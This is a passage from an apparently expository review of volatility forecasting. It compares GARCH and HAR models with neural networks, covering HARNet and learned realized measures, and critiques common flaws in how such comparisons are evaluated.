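Some of these studies score forecasts with losses that are not robust. Liu and So (2020), in *A GARCH Model with Artificial Neural Networks*, used absolute errors on powers of the daily returns, which can reward a model for forecasting too low. The KOSPI 200 comparison also used absolute errors, along with errors adjusted for the level of volatility. A similar bias can arise in training. Koo and Kim (2022), in *A Hybrid Prediction Model Integrating GARCH Models With a Distribution Manipulation Strategy*, were concerned that volatility values crowd together near zero, which can hurt a network's predictions. Reshaping the values, for example by taking logarithms, may help the network learn. But converting the average logarithm back does not give the average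 variance, so the researcher has to correct for this before comparing the network with GARCH.

**Future data in the inputs.** Some researchers split a volatility series into smooth and rough components before training, and apply the procedure to the whole series at once. The components for today then depend on what happens tomorrow. A three-day centered average is the simplest case:

$$S_t = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(r_{t-1}^2 + r_t^2 + r_{t+1}^2\right)$$

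If returns are independent with constant variance, $S_t$ has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{3}$ with tomorrow's squared return and so explains a third of its variation. A perfect forecaster in the earlier GARCH example could explain only 6%. Scaling the inputs by the highest value in the whole sample is a milder version of the same fault, because the training inputs then contain information about how bad the worst future crisis will be. Deng and colleagues calculated their scaling factors from the training data alone, and Lian and colleagues recalculated theirs at each update, so neither study has this problem.

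**An outdated GARCH model.** GARCH parameters drift over time, as the two studies of the Dow Jones index showed. If a researcher retrains the network every month but estimates GARCH only once, the network is fitted to more recent data. The comparison is even less fair if GARCH has to forecast the entire test period from the last day of training. With $\alpha+\beta = 0.98$, less than 1% of the initial gap from the long-run variance remains after a year, so the GARCH forecast becomes nearly constant and any model that uses new returns will beat it.

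Networks start from random weights, so two training runs give different forecasts, and reporting only the best run can make a network look better than it is. If the losses from different runs are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of ten will typically be 3% better than the average run, which is as large as many reported gains. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the results of ten runs, and Lian and colleagues averaged three.

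Lian and colleagues trained each kind of LSTM 27 times per asset, using three seeds for each of nine combinations of settings, and chose the settings by their error in the evaluation period itself. They disclose this, but their Diebold–Mariano tests treat the chosen settings as if they had been fixed in advance. A superior predictive ability (SPA) test that included all nine combinations would have been more appropriate, because it corrects for picking the best of several models.

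### The wins that remain

Deng and colleagues' result is the most credible. Their daily targets do not overlap, they chose the settings on earlier data, and their networks had the lowest average losses under both MSE and QLIKE, although the best version differed between the two. The main weaknesses are the selection of shares and the missing benchmarks. A stronger test would cover all S&P 100 shares, include A-PARCH and Taylor–Schwert, refit every model regularly and apply an SPA test.

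GARCH-LSTM also still beats GARCH(1,1) at one week when the overlap is removed, but its advantage over GJR and long-memory GARCH is much smaller. On the euro–dollar rate, the only currency pair in these tests, the gain over GJR was 0.001, so Hansen and Lunde's finding for exchange rates still holds. All the networks that did well on daily returns have a built-in, GARCH-like memory of past variance. LSTMs without this memory did worse than GARCH(1,1) on every asset in Zhao and colleagues' data and had mixed results on Deng and colleagues' eight shares.

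## What intraday prices add, and why HAR replaced GARCH as the benchmark

GARCH(1,1) updates its volatility estimate with one noisy squared return a day. Suppose a share's daily volatility has been 1% for months and suddenly doubles to 2%, so that its variance jumps from 1 to 4. Realized variance from 78 five-minute returns has a standard error of 16%, so about two times in three it will be between 3.4 and 4.6 that day. The squared daily return is far less precise and, if returns are normal, has a 38% chance of being below the old variance of 1.

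With the earlier parameters ($\omega = 0.02$, $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.93$), the GARCH forecast for the next day rises only to 1.15 on average. If the true variance stays at 4, the average forecast reaches only 2.1 after ten days at that level. A larger $\alpha$ would make the model react faster, but it would also raise the forecast after every return that was large only by chance. Realized variance is precise enough that a model can give it a much larger weight.

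Andersen, Bollerslev and colleagues gave this explanation in *Modeling and Forecasting Realized Volatility* (2003) and tested it on three exchange rates. They fitted their models to ten years of data ending in December 1996 and forecast the next 596 days. Their model filters the logarithm of realized volatility (the square root of realized variance) to allow for very persistent shocks, then regresses the result on its values from the previous five days. They also fitted the same model to absolute daily returns, which separates the effect of the data from the effect of the formula. The table shows the $R^2$ of the one-day forecasts.

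| Model | Data | Mark–dollar | Yen–dollar | Yen–mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log regression | Realized volatility | 0.249 | 0.329 | 0.355 |
| Log regression | Absolute daily returns | 0.028 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| GARCH(1,1) | Daily returns | 0.096 | 0.297 | 0.300 |
| Long-memory EGARCH | Daily returns | 0.037 | 0.373 | 0.263 |
| Long-memory EGARCH | Half-hourly returns | 0.266 | 0.380 | 0.404 |

Switching from absolute returns to realized volatility raised the regression's $R^2$ by more than 0.2 for all three exchange rates. With daily data, the same regression did worse than GARCH(1,1) on all three, so its formula did not explain its success. EGARCH also improved with intraday returns, though hardly at all for yen–dollar.

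The realized-volatility regression had a large advantage over GARCH(1,1) only for mark–dollar. At a ten-day horizon, GARCH(1,1) had the higher $R^2$ for yen–mark, 0.328 against 0.293. The test period includes a few days in October 1998 when the yen moved exceptionally far, and such days can dominate an $R^2$. Andersen and colleagues ran further tests, some of which excluded those days, and the realized-volatility regression was usually the most accurate model.

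### HAR: a regression on three averages

The model that became standard is simpler. Corsi's *A Simple Approximate Long-Memory Model of Realized Volatility* (2009) starts from the idea that traders have different horizons. Some trade daily, some adjust their holdings weekly, and institutions such as pension funds may act monthly or less often. Short-term traders pay attention to long-term volatility, but long-term investors mostly ignore the day's volatility.

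Let $y_t$ be realized volatility on day $t$, and let $\bar y_t^{w}$ and $\bar y_t^{m}$ be its averages over the last 5 and 22 trading days. Each group's expected volatility depends on past volatility at its own horizon and on the expectation for the next longer horizon:

$$M = c_m + \phi_m \bar y_t^{m}, \qquad W = c_w + \phi_w \bar y_t^{w} + \gamma_w M, \qquad \hat y_{t+1} = c_d + \phi_d y_t + \gamma_d W$$

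Substituting $M$ into $W$, and $W$ into the daily equation, leaves a linear regression with three inputs:

$$\hat y_{t+1} = c + \beta_d y_t + \beta_w \bar y_t^{w} + \beta_m \bar y_t^{m}$$

where $\beta_d = \phi_d$, $\beta_w = \gamma_d\phi_w$ and $\beta_m = \gamma_d\gamma_w\phi_m$. This is the heterogeneous autoregressive model, or HAR. Because realized volatility is observable, ordinary least squares can estimate the four coefficients, and there is no need for the iterative likelihood procedure that GARCH requires. The regression works equally well if the story about traders is wrong.

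For S&P 500 futures from 1990 to 2007, with volatility in percent a year, Corsi estimated $c = 0.781$, $\beta_d = 0.372$, $\beta_w = 0.343$ and $\beta_m = 0.224$. Suppose volatility had been 15% for a month and then rose to 30% yesterday. The weekly average is now 18% and the monthly average 15.7%, so the forecast for today is

$$0.781 + 0.372 \times 30 + 0.343 \times 18 + 0.224 \times 15.7 = 21.6$$

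Without the jump, the forecast would have been 14.9%. A one-day doubling of volatility therefore raises the HAR forecast by 45%. In the GARCH example, the same doubling raised the variance forecast by 15% on average, or only 7% in volatility terms.

Yesterday's volatility enters all three averages, so its total weight is $0.372 + 0.343/5 + 0.224/22 = 0.451$. Each of the four days before it has a weight of 0.079, each of the 17 days before those has 0.010, and older days have none. These stepped weights are a crude restriction on a regression with 22 separate lags. Corsi's tests rejected the restriction for all three assets he studied, but HAR had a better BIC than the unrestricted regression each time.

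### How three averages imitate long memory

The autocorrelation of realized volatility falls quickly at first and then very slowly, a pattern called long memory. GARCH(1,1) has trouble reproducing this pattern because the effect of a shock on its forecasts always shrinks at the same daily rate. At the example's rate of 2%, the effect falls by 17% between day 1 and day 10, then by 84% between day 10 and day 100. Under long memory, the effect falls by about the same proportion each time the horizon grows tenfold, or about 75% for the degree of memory that Andersen and colleagues estimated.

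HAR comes close to this. If one feeds the S&P 500 forecasts back into the equation to forecast further ahead, a one-day shock of 10 points adds 4.5 points to the forecast for the next day, 1.7 points after ten days and 0.5 points after a hundred. The effect therefore falls by 62% between day 1 and day 10, and by 70% between day 10 and day 100. The daily term accounts for the steep initial drop, while the weekly and monthly averages retain part of the shock. Some of the effect lasts beyond the 22-day window because the raised forecasts enter later averages.

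Corsi simulated 600 years of data from a HAR model, and the simulated autocorrelations matched those of the Swiss franc–dollar rate at lags of more than 100 days. He had chosen the coefficients to give realistic results, so the match shows only that HAR can imitate long memory. At long enough lags, HAR's autocorrelations decay at a constant rate.

In out-of-sample forecasts, HAR was about as accurate as ARFIMA, a model with true long memory, even though Corsi gave ARFIMA a small advantage by estimating its memory parameter on the whole sample. HAR may imitate long memory less well at longer horizons. Kilic (2026), in *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models*, found that ARFIMA generally forecast best at a one-month horizon for the S&P 500 and for 40 US shares.

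### Log-HAR and other variants

Realized volatility is very skewed, so a few crisis days can dominate a least-squares regression. Log-HAR reduces their influence by using logarithms:

$$\ln \hat y_{t+1} = c + \beta_d \ln y_t + \beta_w \ln \bar y_t^{w} + \beta_m \ln \bar y_t^{m}$$

Taking logarithms also keeps every forecast positive, but converting the forecast back requires a correction. If the regression errors are normal with variance $s^2$, the expected volatility is $\exp(\ln \hat y_{t+1} + s^2/2)$ and the expected variance is $\exp(2\ln \hat y_{t+1} + 2s^2)$. With $s = 0.3$, the correction adds 4.6% to the volatility forecast and 20% to the variance forecast. Squaring the corrected volatility forecast gives a variance forecast that is 9% too low.

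Fitting HAR to the logarithm of realized variance can make its forecasts more accurate. *The "Rough" HAR Model* (2026) tested daily forecasts of realized variance for 40 shares between 2015 and 2026, refitting each model on the last 500 days. It reports that Log-HAR's MSE was 7% to 30% below HAR's for six of those shares, including Apple and Amazon.

Much of this gain may come from no longer fitting the regression to raw variances. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compared models on 40 US shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. In one-day-ahead forecasts, a HAR fitted to realized variance had an average QLIKE 19% higher than Log-HAR's, while a HAR fitted to realized volatility practically matched Log-HAR. A neural network that beats a HAR fitted to variances may therefore have beaten a poor version of the model.

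Three other variants are common:

- HAR-J adds a term for jumps, which it measures by comparing realized variance with a similar estimate that sudden price moves hardly affect.
- HAR-RS (also called SHAR) splits yesterday's realized variance into "good" volatility from rising prices and "bad" volatility from falling ones, and gives each its own weight.
- HARQ puts less weight on yesterday's realized variance when the intraday returns suggest a large measurement error.

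Extensions of HAR don't consistently improve its forecasts. On the same six shares, HARQ's MSE ranged from 7% below HAR's to 16% above it. In Brini's one-day comparison, HAR-J and HAR-RS were within 3% of a HAR fitted in the same way, and HARQ was about 7% worse.

### GARCH and HAR on the same days

The most recent direct comparison is Kayaki and Lee's *Asymmetric Long-Memory GARCH* (2026). They forecast the last 30% of each sample one day ahead, refitting the models every 250 days on all earlier data. The data for the five share indices run from 2000 to June 2018, which leaves about 1,400 days of forecasts. The Bitcoin data run from 2012 to January 2025. The GARCH models for the indices used returns from market open to close, so overnight moves did not distort the comparison with realized variance.

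The table shows each model's QLIKE. The third column gives the best of six models that use only returns, including versions of GARCH with leverage effects, long memory or both.

| Market | GARCH(1,1) | Best returns-only model | HAR | GARCH(1,1) loss ratio to HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.377 | 0.335 | 0.245 | 1.54 |
| FTSE 100 | 0.281 | 0.265 | 0.253 | 1.11 |
| DAX | 0.221 | 0.203 | 0.175 | 1.26 |
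| Nikkei 225 | 0.369 | 0.333 | 0.293 | 1.26 |
| KOSPI | 0.213 | 0.173 | 0.141 | 1.51 |
| Bitcoin | 0.336 | 0.312 | 0.280 | 1.20 |

HAR had the lowest loss in all six markets, even when compared with a returns-only model chosen after the results were known. Kayaki and Lee do not test HAR directly against GARCH(1,1). But in a companion paper that uses the same data, *Long-memory GARCH via a two-dimensional Markov chain* (2026), HAR was significantly better in every market than a long-memory GARCH whose losses were close to those of GARCH(1,1).

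HAR learns the level of realized variance and GARCH does not, so part of the gap may come from a difference in level rather than from better information. For the FTSE 100, GARCH forecasts that were consistently 28% too high would explain the whole gap. For the S&P 500, they would have to be about 75% too high, which is hard to believe.

The ranking of models also depends on the loss function. In *Improving volatility forecasts of the Nikkei 225 stock index* (2025), EGARCH models with intraday measures beat conventional GARCH models under QLIKE, but under MSE they did not beat the ordinary EGARCH model.

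### The GARCH equation with intraday data

HAR differs from GARCH(1,1) in both its formula and its data. Realized GARCH, which Peter Hansen and colleagues published in 2012, keeps a GARCH-type formula and changes the data. In its simplest form, *Realized GARCH* replaces the squared return with realized variance:

$$h_{t+1} = \omega + \gamma\,RV_t + \beta h_t$$

A second equation links realized variance to $h_t$. It allows the two to differ in level, for example because realized variance omits overnight price changes, and it lets the model forecast several days ahead.

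Setting $\omega = 0.02$, $\gamma = 0.40$ and $\beta = 0.58$ gives the same long-run variance and persistence (0.98) as the earlier GARCH example. When the true variance jumps from 1 to 4 and stays there, the average forecast rises to 2.2 after one day and 3.3 after three, so the recursive formula does not explain why GARCH(1,1) is slow. The formula is still weak at longer horizons. Huang, Liu and Wang (2015), in *Modeling Long Memory Volatility Using Realized Measures of Volatility*, found that Realized GARCH could not fully reproduce long memory, and they added HAR's weekly and monthly averages to the model.

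Brini left Realized GARCH out of his comparison because it also needs daily returns. But he included the multiplicative error model (MEM), which has the same recursion as GARCH(1,1) with realized volatility as its only input:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha y_t + \beta \mu_t$$

Here $\mu_{t+1}$ is the volatility forecast. Brini refitted the MEM and Log-HAR every day on the last 1,000 days. Averaged over the 50 assets, the MEM's QLIKE was higher than Log-HAR's by 1.6% one day ahead, 4% a week ahead and 13% a month ahead.

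So for next-day forecasts, the GARCH recursion is almost as good as Log-HAR once it has the same data. The 1.6% gap is small compared with the 11% to 54% by which GARCH(1,1)'s loss exceeded HAR's in the six markets above. These figures come from different assets and slightly different versions of HAR, so they can't be subtracted from one another, but they differ so much that there is little doubt the data matter more than the formula. The 2003 exchange-rate test also supports this conclusion. The formula matters more at a month than at a day, as one would expect from a model whose shocks fade at a constant rate, but even at a month the MEM stayed in the model confidence set for most of the 40 shares.

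Christensen and colleagues describe HAR, a regression with four coefficients, as the benchmark that has largely replaced GARCH(1,1). The choice of benchmark matters a great deal when judging a neural network with intraday inputs. Suppose such a network had a QLIKE loss 20% below GARCH(1,1)'s. On the FTSE 100, where HAR's loss was 10% below GARCH(1,1)'s, the network would also have beaten HAR. On the S&P 500, where HAR's loss was 35% below GARCH(1,1)'s, the network would have done much worse than HAR.

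When a network that uses realized variance beats a GARCH model that doesn't, the result shows the value of the data, not of the network. GARCH(1,1) remains a sensible benchmark where there are no reliable intraday prices. Otherwise, the network should be compared with a model that uses the same intraday data, either a well-fitted HAR or a GARCH model that includes the data in its recursion.

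## Studies in which neural networks beat HAR

The early neural models that competed with HAR were closely related to it. *Forecasting realized volatility models* added a small network with logistic units to HAR, and this version outperformed the linear models on the S&P 500's daily volatility from 2000 to 2005. McAleer and Medeiros (2011), in *Forecasting realized volatility with linear and nonlinear univariate models*, also compared a network-based model with linear ones, using daily data on S&P 500 and FTSE 100 futures. In 2020, Bucci used recurrent networks and monthly data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Volatility Forecasting with Machine Learning and Intraday Commonality*, report that Bucci's networks beat all the traditional econometric methods at forecasting the S&P index's monthly volatility. A monthly series is very short for a network, though, since even fifty years of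 data contain only 600 observations.

### Twenty-nine Dow Jones shares

Christensen and colleagues ran a much broader test, forecasting the realized variance of 29 of the 30 Dow Jones shares with data from January 2001 to December 2017. They trained each network on the first 2,964 days, used the next 424 to choose among training runs, and scored the forecasts on the last 847. The test period begins in August 2014, so it includes the flash crash of August 2015 but not the 2008 financial crisis or the 2020 pandemic crash.

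The feedforward networks were small, with one to four hidden layers and 2, 6, 14 or 30 hidden units in total. Christensen and colleagues trained each network 100 times from different random weights and averaged the forecasts of the ten runs with the lowest error on the 424 validation days. They re-estimated HAR every day on a rolling window but never updated the networks' weights during the test, which put the networks at a disadvantage.

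They compared the models using two sets of inputs. The first contained only HAR's three inputs: realized variance over the last day, week and month. The second added nine predictors. Four describe the company: the volatility implied by its option prices, an indicator for days with earnings announcements, its return over the past week and the change in its trading volume. The other five are the VIX, the squared daily return on Hong Kong's Hang Seng share index, an index of US business conditions, the change in a short-term interest rate and an index of uncertainty about economic policy.

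The table shows each model's loss ratio under MSE, averaged over the 29 shares. The benchmark in both columns is a HAR fitted to realized variance with the usual three inputs. Elastic net is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree sorts days into groups by thresholds on the predictors and forecasts the group's average outcome.

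| Model | HAR's three inputs | All twelve inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| Log-HAR | 0.995 | 0.901 |
| Elastic net | 0.999 | 0.916 |
| Random forest | 1.020 | 0.901 |
| Network, 2 units | 0.969 | 0.889 |
| Network, 6 units | 0.958 | 0.885 |
| Network, 14 units | 0.954 | 0.898 |
| Network, 30 units | 0.990 | 0.944 |

With the same three inputs, all four networks beat HAR by 1% to 5%. The 14-unit network's MSE was also 4% below Log-HAR's. This part of the study best isolates the effect of using a network, because no model had better data than another.

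With all twelve inputs, the best network's MSE was 11.5% below HAR's, but most of that improvement did not require a network. Log-HAR and the random forest each improved by about 10% when given the same extra predictors. The best network's MSE was only 1.7% below that of this expanded Log-HAR. Christensen and colleagues tested eight network versions, because they also scored each network's single best run. Four beat Log-HAR and four did worse, by up to 4.7%, so someone choosing a network before seeing the results could not have counted on a gain.

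The networks may have learned much of what Log-HAR gains by taking logarithms. Christensen and colleagues estimated how each model's forecast for Apple changes with the previous day's realized variance, and the network's forecast changed more like Log-HAR's than HAR's. In every type of model they examined, the most influential predictors were the last day's and last week's realized variance and the implied volatility. Implied volatility is a kind of forecast, because option traders take into account news that past prices do not yet reflect. The networks and the random forest gave implied volatility more weight than the linear models did.

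Christensen and colleagues also calculated a model confidence set at the 90% level for each share. With all twelve inputs, the set included the networks for about 80% of the shares and HAR for 20% to 40%. But it also included Log-HAR for many of the shares, so this test doesn't establish that the networks were better than Log-HAR.

### Calm and volatile days

A lower average MSE could come from a handful of extreme days, so Christensen and colleagues divided the test days into ten groups by realized variance. With all twelve inputs, the six-unit network and the random forest had a lower MSE than HAR in every group. The improvement was smallest, at about 7%, on the most volatile tenth of days, which matter most to a risk manager. Log-HAR had a sizable advantage over HAR only on those days.

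Sorting days by their outcome can be misleading, because a model that always forecasts too low will look good on days that turn out calm. But such a model would look worse on the most volatile days, and the network still beat HAR there, so a difference in the average forecast level can't explain the whole result.

Christensen and colleagues trained the networks on squared error and scored the variance forecasts only by MSE. They do not report QLIKE, which would have given calm days more influence. When they used the forecasts to estimate the risk of large losses, the networks' advantage shrank.

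### Larger gains over a week or a month

The networks did better against HAR at longer horizons. The table below covers forecasts of average realized variance over the next day, week and month, made with all twelve inputs. The six-unit network had the lowest MSE of the eight network versions at every horizon.

| Horizon | Log-HAR against HAR | Random forest against HAR | Six-unit network against HAR | Six-unit network against Log-HAR |
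|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.885 | 0.983 |
| One week | 0.970 | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.891 |
| One month | 0.919 | 0.604 | 0.786 | 0.906 |

The network's gain over Log-HAR rose from under 2% at one day to about 10% at a week or a month. The random forest did better still, with an MSE 40% below HAR's at one month. But with only HAR's three inputs, its monthly MSE was 2% above HAR's, so its gain at that horizon depended on the extra predictors. Linear models of raw variance did not benefit from those predictors. With all twelve inputs, a plain linear regression did 29% worse than HAR, and even elastic net did 11% worse.

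Christensen and colleagues think the networks and the random forest were better at reproducing long memory. As evidence, they compare the autocorrelation of each model's fitted values in the training data. The fitted values were about equally persistent at the one-day horizon, but at one month those from the random forest and the network were visibly more persistent than those from HAR.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The HAR in that comparison had three inputs and the other two models had twelve, including some that change slowly, such as the index of business conditions. Slow-moving inputs would make the fitted values more persistent even if the model captured the memory of volatility no better than HAR. In the more informative comparison, with equal inputs, the best network's MSE was 5% below HAR's at one day, 7% below at one week and 10% below at one month,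 so some of the larger gain at long horizons seems to come from the networks themselves.

The monthly results also rest on limited data, because the 847 test days contain only 38 separate months. Volatility tends to rise and fall in all 29 shares at the same time, so one unusual episode could affect the result for nearly every share.

### Sensitivity to the training period

Christensen and colleagues repeated the one-day test with shorter training periods and 200 validation days, which left more days for testing. With 1,000 training days, the test period begins around the end of 2005 and includes the financial crisis. With 2,000, it begins in late 2009, after the worst of the crisis. The table shows loss ratios against HAR for the best and worst of the eight network versions, chosen after the results were known.

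| Model and inputs | 1,000 training days | 2,000 training days | 2,964 training days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-HAR, three inputs | 0.905 | 1.025 | 0.995 |
| Elastic net, three inputs | 0.864 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Best network, three inputs | 0.835 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Log-HAR, twelve inputs | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.901 |
| Elastic net, twelve inputs | 0.827 | 0.950 | 0.916 |
| Random forest, twelve inputs | 0.849 | 0.918 | 0.901 |
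| Best network, twelve inputs | 0.802 | 0.933 | 0.885 |
| Worst network, twelve inputs | 0.930 | 1.203 | 0.944 |

In the test that includes 2008, the best network's MSE was 16.5% below HAR's with the same three inputs, compared with 5% in the main test. Elastic net, which is also a linear model, had an MSE 13.6% below HAR's, so most of the network's gain came from HAR doing badly, probably because crisis days distorted its least-squares fit. In a direct comparison, the network's MSE was 2.7% below elastic net's.

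The results with 2,000 training days are much less favorable to the networks. With HAR's inputs, only one of the eight networks beat HAR, by 1.7%, which was practically the same margin as elastic net's. With all twelve inputs, the best network matched Log-HAR and was slightly behind the random forest, while the worst network's MSE was 20% above HAR's. Christensen and colleagues describe the results from the shorter training periods as broadly in line with their main findings, but that description is hard to reconcile with the 2,000-day test.

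The networks may have lost their advantage partly because their weights were fixed. By the end of 2017, the networks in the 2,000-day test were using eight-year-old weights, while HAR had been updated every day. Regular retraining might have restored the advantage, but Christensen and colleagues lacked the computing power to try it. The best networks had 2 units in both tests with shorter training periods and 6 or 14 units in the main test.

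The study is good evidence that a small network can beat a HAR fitted to raw variance. The evidence that it can beat Log-HAR or a penalized regression with the same inputs is much weaker, at least for next-day forecasts. Later researchers who tried similar networks failed to reproduce the gains.

### Training one network on many shares

Christensen and colleagues trained a separate network for each share, so each network had about 3,000 days to learn from. Zhang and colleagues combined the data on 93 large US shares from July 2011 to June 2021. If volatility follows similar rules across these shares, a network can learn those rules from 93 times as many observations as one share provides. The observations contain less than 93 times as much information, because the logarithms of two shares' daily realized variances have an average correlation of about 0.5. But a pattern that appears in many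 shares is less likely to be noise than one that appears in only one.

They were mainly interested in volatility within the day, over intervals of 10, 30 or 65 minutes. They first measured how closely each share's volatility follows the market's by regressing the logarithm of its realized variance on the average for all 93 shares. At the daily horizon, the market average explained 36% of the variation in a typical month, compared with 74% for 65-minute intervals. A pooled model therefore has more common behavior to exploit within the day.

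Zhang and colleagues trained their models in three ways:

- a separate model for each share, using only that share's past volatility
- one model for all shares, with the same inputs
- one model for all shares, with the market's past volatility as an additional input

They pooled data across shares for the linear models as well as the networks. One of the linear models was a HAR adapted to intraday data, which adds the latest interval's volatility and the usual volatility for that time of day. Pooling can help a linear regression too, so this comparison is fairer than one between a pooled network and a HAR fitted to one share. The target was the logarithm of realized variance, so the linear models also had the advantage that Log-HAR has over HAR.

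Pooling the data and adding market volatility improved the forecasts of most models. The networks did better than both the linear regressions and the tree-based models, including on shares that were not in the training data. This is stronger evidence against overfitting than another test on the same shares would be, because the networks could not have memorized the peculiarities of the new companies.

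The test years begin in July 2015 and include the crash of March 2020, which happened after Christensen and colleagues' data end. However, to limit the influence of extreme values, Zhang and colleagues replaced the highest 0.5% of each share's values with the value at the 99.5th percentile, and the lowest 0.5% with the value at the 0.5th percentile. In ten years of daily data, the upper limit affects about 12 days per share, many of them probably in March 2020. If they applied this limit to the test data too, as their description suggests, we can learn little from the scores about how well the networks forecast the most volatile days.

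Zhang and colleagues also used the volatilities of separate intervals within the day to forecast volatility over the whole of the next day. Their machine-learning models tended to beat HAR, HARQ and SHAR, but those benchmarks use only daily measures, which do not distinguish a day that was volatile in the morning from one that was volatile just before the close. The result shows that the timing of volatility within the day helps to predict the next day's volatility, but not how much of the gain required a network.

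### A network that starts as HAR

Reisenhofer, Bayer and Hautsch (2022), in *HARNet*, gave their network exactly the same information as HAR, the daily series of realized variance, and changed only how the model combines past days. HAR gives equal weight to each day in its weekly and monthly averages. HARNet learns these weights:

$$W_t = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=0}^{4} a_i\, RV_{t-i}\Big), \qquad M_t = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{j=0}^{3} b_j\, W_{t-5j}\Big)$$

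$$\widehat{RV}_{t+1} = \beta_0 + \beta_d RV_t + \beta_w W_t + \beta_m M_t$$

$W_t$ is a weighted sum of the last five daily values, and $M_t$ is a weighted sum of four such weekly values. If every $a_i$ is 1/5 and every $b_j$ is 1/4, the model is a HAR with a 20-day month. It has 13 parameters, compared with four for HAR. A larger version uses 80 days of data and has 19 parameters.

Training begins from a fitted HAR, so at first the two models make identical forecasts. Reisenhofer and colleagues trained the 13-parameter version on the S&P 500 from 2006 to 2009, using QLIKE as the loss. Ten runs from random weights ended with a median training loss of 5.62, while runs that started from HAR ended at 0.161. All ten random runs finished worse than HAR even on the training data, probably because random weights produce extreme forecasts early in training, which can make QLIKE very large. Testing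 only random starting weights could therefore have made the network itself look poor.

HARNet was tested on the S&P 500, the FTSE and the Dow Jones. For each test year from 2006 to 2020, it was trained on the previous four years. The test years include both crises missing from Christensen and colleagues' main test. However, the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones are nearly the same market.

The gain depended on the loss function. For the 13-parameter version, compared with a HAR fitted by ordinary least squares:

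- Training and scoring on absolute error lowered the median loss by about 12%.
- Training and scoring on QLIKE gave a somewhat smaller but still considerable gain.
- Training and scoring on MSE left the loss almost unchanged.

Reisenhofer and colleagues list absolute error among the robust losses, but Patton showed that it favors forecasts that are too low. The 12% figure is therefore weak evidence of which model forecasts the variance better.

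The QLIKE result is more convincing. HARNets that started from ordinary HAR and trained on QLIKE also beat Log-HAR and weighted HAR on that loss, and their MSE was slightly below ordinary HAR's. When Reisenhofer and colleagues started from Log-HAR instead, further training changed almost nothing.

HARNet's gain over HAR may not come from nonlinearity. Its inputs, past realized variances, are never negative, and as long as their weighted sums stay positive, the function $\max(0, x)$ has no effect. HARNet is then a linear regression on the last 20 days, with some restrictions on the weights. It clearly beat ordinary HAR only when it was trained on a loss other than squared error, which suggests that much of the gain came from training on the loss used for scoring. The comparison doesn't include a HAR whose four coefficients also minimize QLIKE, which would show whether HARNet's learned weights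 improve the forecasts.

Within the last week, HARNet put most of its weight on the latest two days. Reisenhofer and colleagues suggest that a model needs at least two days of data to distinguish a one-day jump from a longer volatile period. Over the last month, the weekly weights declined almost linearly. When they added measures of falling prices and jumps to both HARNet and HAR, the gains over ordinary HAR grew, but the HARNet version using the past 80 days did slightly worse than the corresponding Log-HAR.

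### Learning how to add up a day's returns

HARNet takes one number per day as input, the realized variance. DeepVol, another convolutional network, takes intraday returns directly and learns how to summarize them. It can use information that realized variance discards, such as the order of the returns, but it has to learn from the data that squared returns are a good measure of variance.

Chan and Chan (2026), in *Neural Realized Measures*, published in November 2026, tried a compromise. They kept the squared five-minute returns but let a small network choose how much each one counts:

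$$X_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{t,k}\, r_{t,k}^2, \qquad w_{t,k} = K\,\frac{e^{s_{t,k}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_{t,j}}}$$

The network gives each interval a score $s_{t,k}$, and the second equation turns the scores into positive weights that average one. If the scores are equal, the learned measure equals ordinary realized variance. Suppose a day had only four intervals, with squared returns of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7. Realized variance would be 4.0. With weights of 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.7, the learned measure would be 2.9, so a single burst would raise the next day's forecast by less than it would with realized variance.

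The score depends on the time of day, the size of the squared return compared with its neighbors, two summaries of the whole day, and the shape of the price movement within the five minutes. Chan and Chan trained the network to minimize QLIKE for the next day's forecast, with a penalty for weights far from one. They used the learned measure in three simple linear models, all in logarithms: a regression on the last day alone, a HAR, and MIDAS, which gives past days smoothly changing weights. They compared each model with the same model using the ordinary, equally weighted measure. They also repeated the test with two other daily measures in place of realized variance.

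The data were five-minute prices of six cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin and Ethereum, and the test ran from June 2024 to May 2026. The learned weights lowered QLIKE in all 54 comparisons (six assets, three measures and three linear models).

| Linear model | Mean QLIKE gain | Mean gain in root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Last day only | 7.2% | 3.4% |
| HAR | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| MIDAS | 9.2% | 1.5% |

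The gains in root mean squared error are smaller, probably because a few extreme days dominate it. For Dogecoin, the root mean squared error is about nine times the mean absolute error. Statistical tests that combined the assets favored the learned weights for all three linear models under both losses. But the 54 comparisons are far from independent, because they cover the same two years and the six assets tend to move together.

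A forecaster must also choose a measure and a linear model in advance. When Chan and Chan used earlier validation data to choose them, the average QLIKE was 0.397 with ordinary measures and 0.374 with learned ones, an improvement of 6%. Dogecoin accounts for about half of that difference. The improvement was 8% for Bitcoin and only 2% for BNB, the cryptocurrency associated with the Binance exchange.

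This is a fairer comparison than most, because the benchmarks used the same five-minute data and included a logarithmic HAR. The network had one advantage over the models that use ordinary realized variance, because its inputs also included the highest and lowest price in each interval. But when Chan and Chan removed the inputs that describe price movement within the interval, QLIKE rose by only 1% on average. Removing the time of day or the comparison with neighboring returns raised it by 4% to 5%, so most of the gain came from information that was also in the benchmarks' data, but which they summed without regard to order.

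For the three assets Chan and Chan examined in detail, the network gave less weight to returns that were large compared with their neighbors and more weight to the end of the day. Both make sense, since an isolated jump is less likely to continue than a general rise in volatility, and the last hours are closest to the period being forecast. A linear model could do something similar with a separate coefficient for the last few hours of the day. They did not include such a model, so a simpler method might achieve part of the 7% to 9% gain. The same weights might not help for shares, whose trading day has an opening and a close, because cryptocurrencies trade around the clock.

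More flexible networks did worse on the same data. HARNet had an average QLIKE of 0.442, and DeepVol, which Chan and Chan scaled down to suit the amount of data, had 0.439. Both forecast less accurately than the ordinary linear models on all six assets. A larger DeepVol trained on more data might do better, but with a few years of data per asset, the successful network changed only the weights in an established formula.

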